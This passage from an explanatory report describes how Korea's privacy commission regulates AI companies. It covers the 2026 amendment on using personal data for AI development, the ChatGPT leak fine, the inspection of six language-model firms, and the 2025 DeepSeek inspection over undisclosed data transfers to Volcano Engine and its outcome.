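The National Assembly also passed an amendment on 20 August 2026 that allows some personal information to be used for AI development without pseudonymisation. The new provision takes effect on 9 March 2027.

Until now, companies that needed original recordings or video have had to apply for a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that suspends certain rules for a limited trial. *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (권, 2026) gives as examples detecting telephone scams, which requires real voices, and making delivery robots safer. The amendment turns this into a general procedure with strict conditions. A company must have collected the information lawfully and be unable to develop the technology properly with pseudonymised or anonymised information. The project must also meet a public or social need, and the company must adopt stronger safeguards and obtain the commission's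 approval.

방 reported that, under the plan the commission presented in July, a company will first submit an application. An on-site check and a risk assessment will follow. An expert committee and the commission will then make a decision, with supervision to follow later. The plan does not specify whether KISA will carry out any of the checks.

On 23 November 2026, the commission published a draft decree with more detail. Companies would have to appoint a person responsible for the information and destroy it once they no longer needed it, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정…필요성 소멸 시 정보 파기해야*. The draft also sets out how the commission would review and decide on applications. The commission may still change these proposals.

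Scatter Lab's conduct in 2020 would almost certainly not have qualified for this exception:

| Condition | What Scatter Lab did |
|---|---|
| Lawful collection | Collected children's information without guardians' consent, and information about sex lives without separate consent |
| Pseudonymised or anonymised information is not enough | Did not remove names, numbers and addresses from the training data |
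| Public or social need | Built a chatbot for casual conversation |
| Stronger safeguards | Published identifying details and kept former users' information |
| The commission's approval | Used the messages without asking the commission |

Scatter Lab would have had its best argument on the second condition. Conversations lose some of their training value when a developer removes personal details, and Park's point about the difficulty of finding every detail supports this. But a chatbot does not need real telephone numbers to learn how people talk, and the company could hardly have shown that pseudonymised messages were inadequate without trying them.

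The public need would have been harder to prove, since the sandbox projects that 권 describes aim to prevent fraud, treat badly injured patients or avoid accidents. Even with approval for training, Scatter Lab would probably have needed another legal basis for the reply database, because the exception is for developing AI and the database was part of the running service.

A company building a similar chatbot now would do better to ask its users for specific consent, as the checklist recommends. It would still have to decide what to do about the other person in each conversation, whom it would not have asked.

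## Checking foreign AI apps: ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The commission and KISA could investigate Scatter Lab by visiting its office in Seoul. A foreign AI company may have no office in Korea, and investigators usually cannot inspect its servers. The commission must then rely on what the company tells it, what it can observe from Korea and what other regulators will share. The commission tried all three with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in early 2025, after two years of dealing with OpenAI and other companies.

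### ChatGPT's leak and the inspection of six companies

In March 2023, a software bug exposed some paying ChatGPT users' names, email addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of their card numbers. The exposure lasted nine hours and affected 687 people in Korea. That July, the commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won for missing the deadline for reporting a leak, which was then 24 hours. It did not hold OpenAI responsible for weak security. The Korea Times incorrectly attributed the fine to the exposure itself in its headline, *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users*.

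KISA was already planning guidance with the commission. In May 2023, Cha Yun-ho, head of KISA's personal information investigation team, said that ChatGPT had made the risks clearly visible. Cha promised measures for each stage of processing by the end of June, according to the Asia Business Daily's *KISA "Measures to Address AI Personal Data Threats from ChatGPT..."*. On 3 August, the commission announced a policy on using personal information safely in the age of AI, with principles for each stage of an AI system's development and use. This was probably the promised guidance, but the commission presented the policy as its own in its press release, so KISA's contribution is unclear.

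From November 2023 to March 2024, KISA and the commission carried out a preliminary inspection of six companies that build language models or run services based on them: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Korean companies Naver and Wrtn. A preliminary inspection stops short of a formal investigation and can end in recommendations.

The Asia Business Daily's *Can AI Company Employees See My Conversations with the Chatbot?* reports that the companies generally met the Act's basic requirements. But OpenAI, Google and Meta did not do enough to remove resident registration numbers, card numbers and similar identifiers from their training data. Users also had little way of knowing that human reviewers might read their conversations. On 27 March 2024, the commission recommended that the companies strengthen their safeguards, tell users clearly about human review and make it easier to delete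 what they had typed.

The commission issued these measures, as MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft among AI firms asked to improve privacy measures* (2024) confirms in its summary of the official statement. A later Korea JoongAng Daily article, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), mistakenly attributes them to KISA, perhaps because KISA worked on the inspection.

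The commission also decided to give AI companies the addresses of web pages that exposed Koreans' personal information, which the companies can then exclude from their training data. KISA probably found the pages, since it regularly searches for exposed information online, but the reports do not say who compiled or sent the list.

### Asking questions and reading the privacy policy

DeepSeek, a startup based in Hangzhou, launched its app in Korea on 15 January 2025. The market research firm Wiseapp Retail estimated that about 1.2 million people in Korea were using it on their smartphones by the fourth week of January.

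On 31 January, the commission sent DeepSeek its first questions, asking who was responsible for personal information, what the company collected and why, how it stored and used the information, and whether it shared any. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators in different countries responded to the company, reports that the commission contacted DeepSeek by email because it had no representative in Korea.

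Only the company can answer some of these questions, such as how long it keeps a conversation. But an answer typically takes about two weeks, and several rounds of questions usually follow. The company can also give a false or incomplete answer, or refuse to answer, as the foreign wiki operator did before the commission referred it to law enforcement in 2025.

The commission could establish some violations by reading DeepSeek's privacy policy, without waiting for the company to reply. The policy was available only in Chinese and English, and it lacked details that the Act requires, such as how the company destroys personal information and how to contact its privacy officer. DeepSeek submitted a Korean version on 28 March.

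A privacy policy can be unreliable evidence of what an app does. DeepSeek's policy listed keystroke patterns and rhythms among the data the app collected from users. The company later said that it had written this before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data in any country. The published accounts offer only the company's statement as evidence for this. The policy also did not disclose that the app was sending data to other companies.

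Vague privacy policies remain common among foreign AI companies. In an assessment the commission announced in March 2026, foreign providers of generative AI scored 28.3 points for the content of their policies, compared with 44.6 for Korean ones. Some services described the recipients of users' information only as "partners" or "service providers", according to the Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking* (2026). A reader of such a policy could not tell, for example, which cloud company was receiving the data.

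### Recording what the app sends

Investigators can run an app and record its traffic to find out who receives its data. At a briefing on 7 February 2025, the commission said it was working with "specialized institutions" to set up a test environment for DeepSeek, according to the Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*.

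The press reports do not describe the commission's method, but two researchers at Chonnam National University ran a similar test on DeepSeek's website that month. In *Analysis of Violations in Overseas Transfer and Third-Party Provision of Personal Data*, Shin and Euom (2025) used Burp Suite, a program that captures messages between a browser and a server.

The researchers found that a script on the page sent a log about every 60 seconds to an address under volces.com, which they identified as a service of ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The log contained the user's operating system, browser, screen resolution, time zone and previously visited site. It also contained their test search, "ABCDTEST", which showed that the script was sending what people typed.

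The website sent a second, encrypted stream of data to an outside threat detection service. The researchers found the encryption keys in the page's code, where anyone could read them, and were able to work out that the stream contained a similar log. But they had to infer what many of the fields meant and could not interpret some at all.

It is also hard to tell from traffic where data ends up. Shin and Euom describe volces.com as a server in China, but the network address they recorded for it belonged to Alibaba Cloud and was registered in the United States. The threat detection service seemed to use a Tencent server in Korea. A company can copy data from its first destination to another country, and browser traffic would not show this.

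Recording traffic can prove that a prompt went to another company's server, but not how long it was kept there or whether anyone used it to train a model. The commission needed DeepSeek's records to determine those things, and DeepSeek submitted documents on its overseas transfers during the inspection.

KISA was probably one of the "specialized institutions". It had helped inspect the six language model companies a year earlier, and the Decree lets the commission ask for its technical advice during inspections. The Act also uses the term "specialised institution" for KISA's role at the complaint centre. But the term also has a broad everyday meaning, and neither the report of the briefing nor the later accounts of the findings name the institutions, so KISA's part in the traffic analysis is only a reasonable inference.

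### Contact through Beijing, Seoul and other regulators

KISA's one documented role in the DeepSeek case was to help the commission contact the company. The commission tried to reach DeepSeek's headquarters through KISA's Beijing office, the Korea-China Personal Information Protection Cooperation Center, and also planned to use diplomatic channels.

There seems to be no public record of whether the Beijing office reached anyone at DeepSeek. The company appointed the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee as its local agent on 10 February, three days after the briefing. The office may have contributed to this, but so may the commission's letter or the bad publicity. Such an office can find the right person and pass on a message, but it cannot make a Chinese company open its files because Korean authorities have no power to inspect premises in China.

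A local agent makes it easier to deliver questions, set deadlines and follow up, but DeepSeek's agent, a law firm in Seoul, knew only what the company told it. DeepSeek told the commission that it had paid too little attention to Korean law in its global launch and that it would cooperate. Although DeepSeek had appointed the agent in February, the commission later recommended that it appoint a domestic representative, apparently because it wanted a more formal arrangement.

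The commission also consulted the British, French and Irish data protection authorities. Other regulators can share findings about an app and check whether a company gives them all the same answers, but they apply their own laws and may know no more than the commission. Ireland had sent DeepSeek questions only on 29 January, and France was still analysing the service at the end of that month. Korea JoongAng Daily calls Korea the first country to publish the results of an investigation into DeepSeek, although Italy had already banned the service in January and given its reasons.

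According to PIPC (2026), the commission continued this cooperation in June 2026 by holding a webinar on AI governance with authorities from Britain, Brazil, Croatia and Ghana. It also planned a second webinar, on AI investigations.

### The download pause

DeepSeek stopped offering new downloads in Korea at 6 pm on 15 February 2025 on the commission's recommendation, which Shin and Euom wrongly describe as an order. According to the Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025), the commission expected DeepSeek to take considerable time to comply with the Act and wanted to stop concerns from spreading in the meantime.

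The pause did not protect people who already had the app or used the website, because both continued to work. Nam Seok, head of the commission's investigation bureau, said DeepSeek had no suitable way to deal with apps people had already downloaded, and that blocking was "not easy" because of the nature of the internet. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App 'New Downloads' Suspended... Excessive Personal Data Collection Confirmed* reports that Nam and the vice chair, Choi Jang-hyuk, urged existing users to be careful. Nam also advised them to delete the app or avoid entering personal information, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025).

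Nam was right that blocking is difficult. Many Korean agencies and companies had blocked DeepSeek, but only on their own networks. To block it nationwide, the commission would have needed internet providers to cooperate, and determined users could still have gotten around the block.

European cases also suggest that regulators have limited control over a foreign app. When Italy's regulator asked DeepSeek for information, the company replied that it had removed its app from Italian stores and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. The regulator found that the website still worked and banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data. In June 2025, Berlin's regulator asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app from their German stores, but neither removed it.

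But DeepSeek could have reduced the risk to existing users, without the commission blocking it, by no longer sending their prompts to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. It stopped on 10 April, 54 days after the pause began. (One newspaper gives 10 March, but three other accounts give April.) Until then, DeepSeek was presumably still passing on the prompts of people in Korea who continued to use it.

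The commission may not have known enough to demand this sooner. It had established by 17 February that user information was going to ByteDance, but on 27 March its chair, Ko Hak-soo, said it was still investigating the details, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply..."* (2025). In the meantime, existing users depended mainly on the commission's warning, which helped only those who heard and followed it.

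At the same briefing, Ko encouraged companies to use open-source models, which include DeepSeek's. A company that runs such a model on its own computers does not have to send prompts to DeepSeek. The pause and the inspection concerned DeepSeek's own service.

### What the commission found

The commission adopted its findings on 23 April and published them the next day, less than three months after sending its first questions. The inspection of the six language model companies had taken about five months.

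| Finding | DeepSeek's response |
|---|---|
| It sent users' information to three companies in China and one in the United States without their consent and without disclosing this | Gave the commission documents on the transfers, and later disclosed the four recipients in its policy |
| It sent the full text of prompts to Volcano Engine | Said it used the cloud service to improve security and the user interface; stopped the transfers on 10 April |
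| It used prompts to train AI without letting users opt out | Added an opt-out on 17 March |
| It claimed not to collect information from children under 14, but did not check users' ages | Added age checks during the inspection |

DeepSeek's main defence was that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance and would use the information only to run and improve the service, not for marketing, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The commission replied that sending whole prompts was unnecessary for those purposes. Legal separation may reassure people who distrust ByteDance, TikTok's owner, but it does not help DeepSeek much, because Volcano Engine was still another company and DeepSeek had not told users that it was receiving their prompts.

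Nam acknowledged that ChatGPT and other AI services also send data abroad, but said that DeepSeek, unlike them, had done so without informing users or getting their permission.

The rules on training are less strict. The commission had rejected Scatter Lab's use of old conversations to build a new service, but in DeepSeek's case it accepted an opt-out setting, which users who object have to find. This is in line with its view that improving the same service usually needs no new consent.

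The number of people affected is uncertain. Radio Free Asia reports that the commission estimated 1.5 million, and that about 50,000 people a day used DeepSeek in the month before the pause. Multiplying 50,000 by 30 days gives 1.5 million. If the commission calculated its estimate this way, it counted someone who used DeepSeek on ten days as ten people. The daily average is also hard to reconcile with Wiseapp Retail's estimate of 1.2 million users in a single week.

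### The recommendations and the follow-up

The commission issued both corrective and improvement recommendations, according to the Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*. It makes corrective recommendations when a company has clearly broken the law, and improvement recommendations when a violation is less clear but the company should still do better.

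The corrective recommendations required DeepSeek to:

- establish a legal basis for sending personal information abroad;
- destroy the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine;
- publish its privacy policy in Korean.

The commission also advised DeepSeek to follow the March 2024 protection measures, find and destroy any information collected from children, improve security throughout its systems and appoint a domestic representative. The reports mention no fine.

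A company has 10 days to accept a corrective recommendation. If it accepts, the recommendation has the force of a corrective order, and the company must report on its progress within 60 days. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek notified the commission of its acceptance on 28 April. Downloads resumed that day, after a pause of just over ten weeks. The commission did not have to approve the resumption because it had not imposed the pause.

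The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial, perhaps because nobody could confirm that day everything DeepSeek had agreed to do. DeepSeek's new policy was in Korean, had a supplement for Korea and said users could refuse the transfer of their information abroad. But a commission official said nobody had yet verified that the prompts at Volcano Engine had been deleted, because the commission first needed to see the relevant records.

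The option to refuse transfers is also weaker than consent. Shin and Euom explain that the Act generally requires a company to obtain separate consent before sending personal information abroad. DeepSeek may have relied on an exception, but the published accounts do not identify one.

DeepSeek was more cooperative in Korea than in Italy, where the ban was still in force a year later. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the commission's record of tough enforcement, which made the threat of penalties credible. DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to comply. According to Ko, the company told the commission that it considered Korea an important market, but told Italy's regulator that it had no plans to enter the Italian market.

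In April 2025, the commission planned at least two follow-up checks. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. That day, the commission presented a finding on DeepSeek's pause and corrective measures in the final round of a competition for good administrative practice. The commission was evidently pleased with the outcome, but there appears to be no published confirmation that Volcano Engine deleted the prompts.
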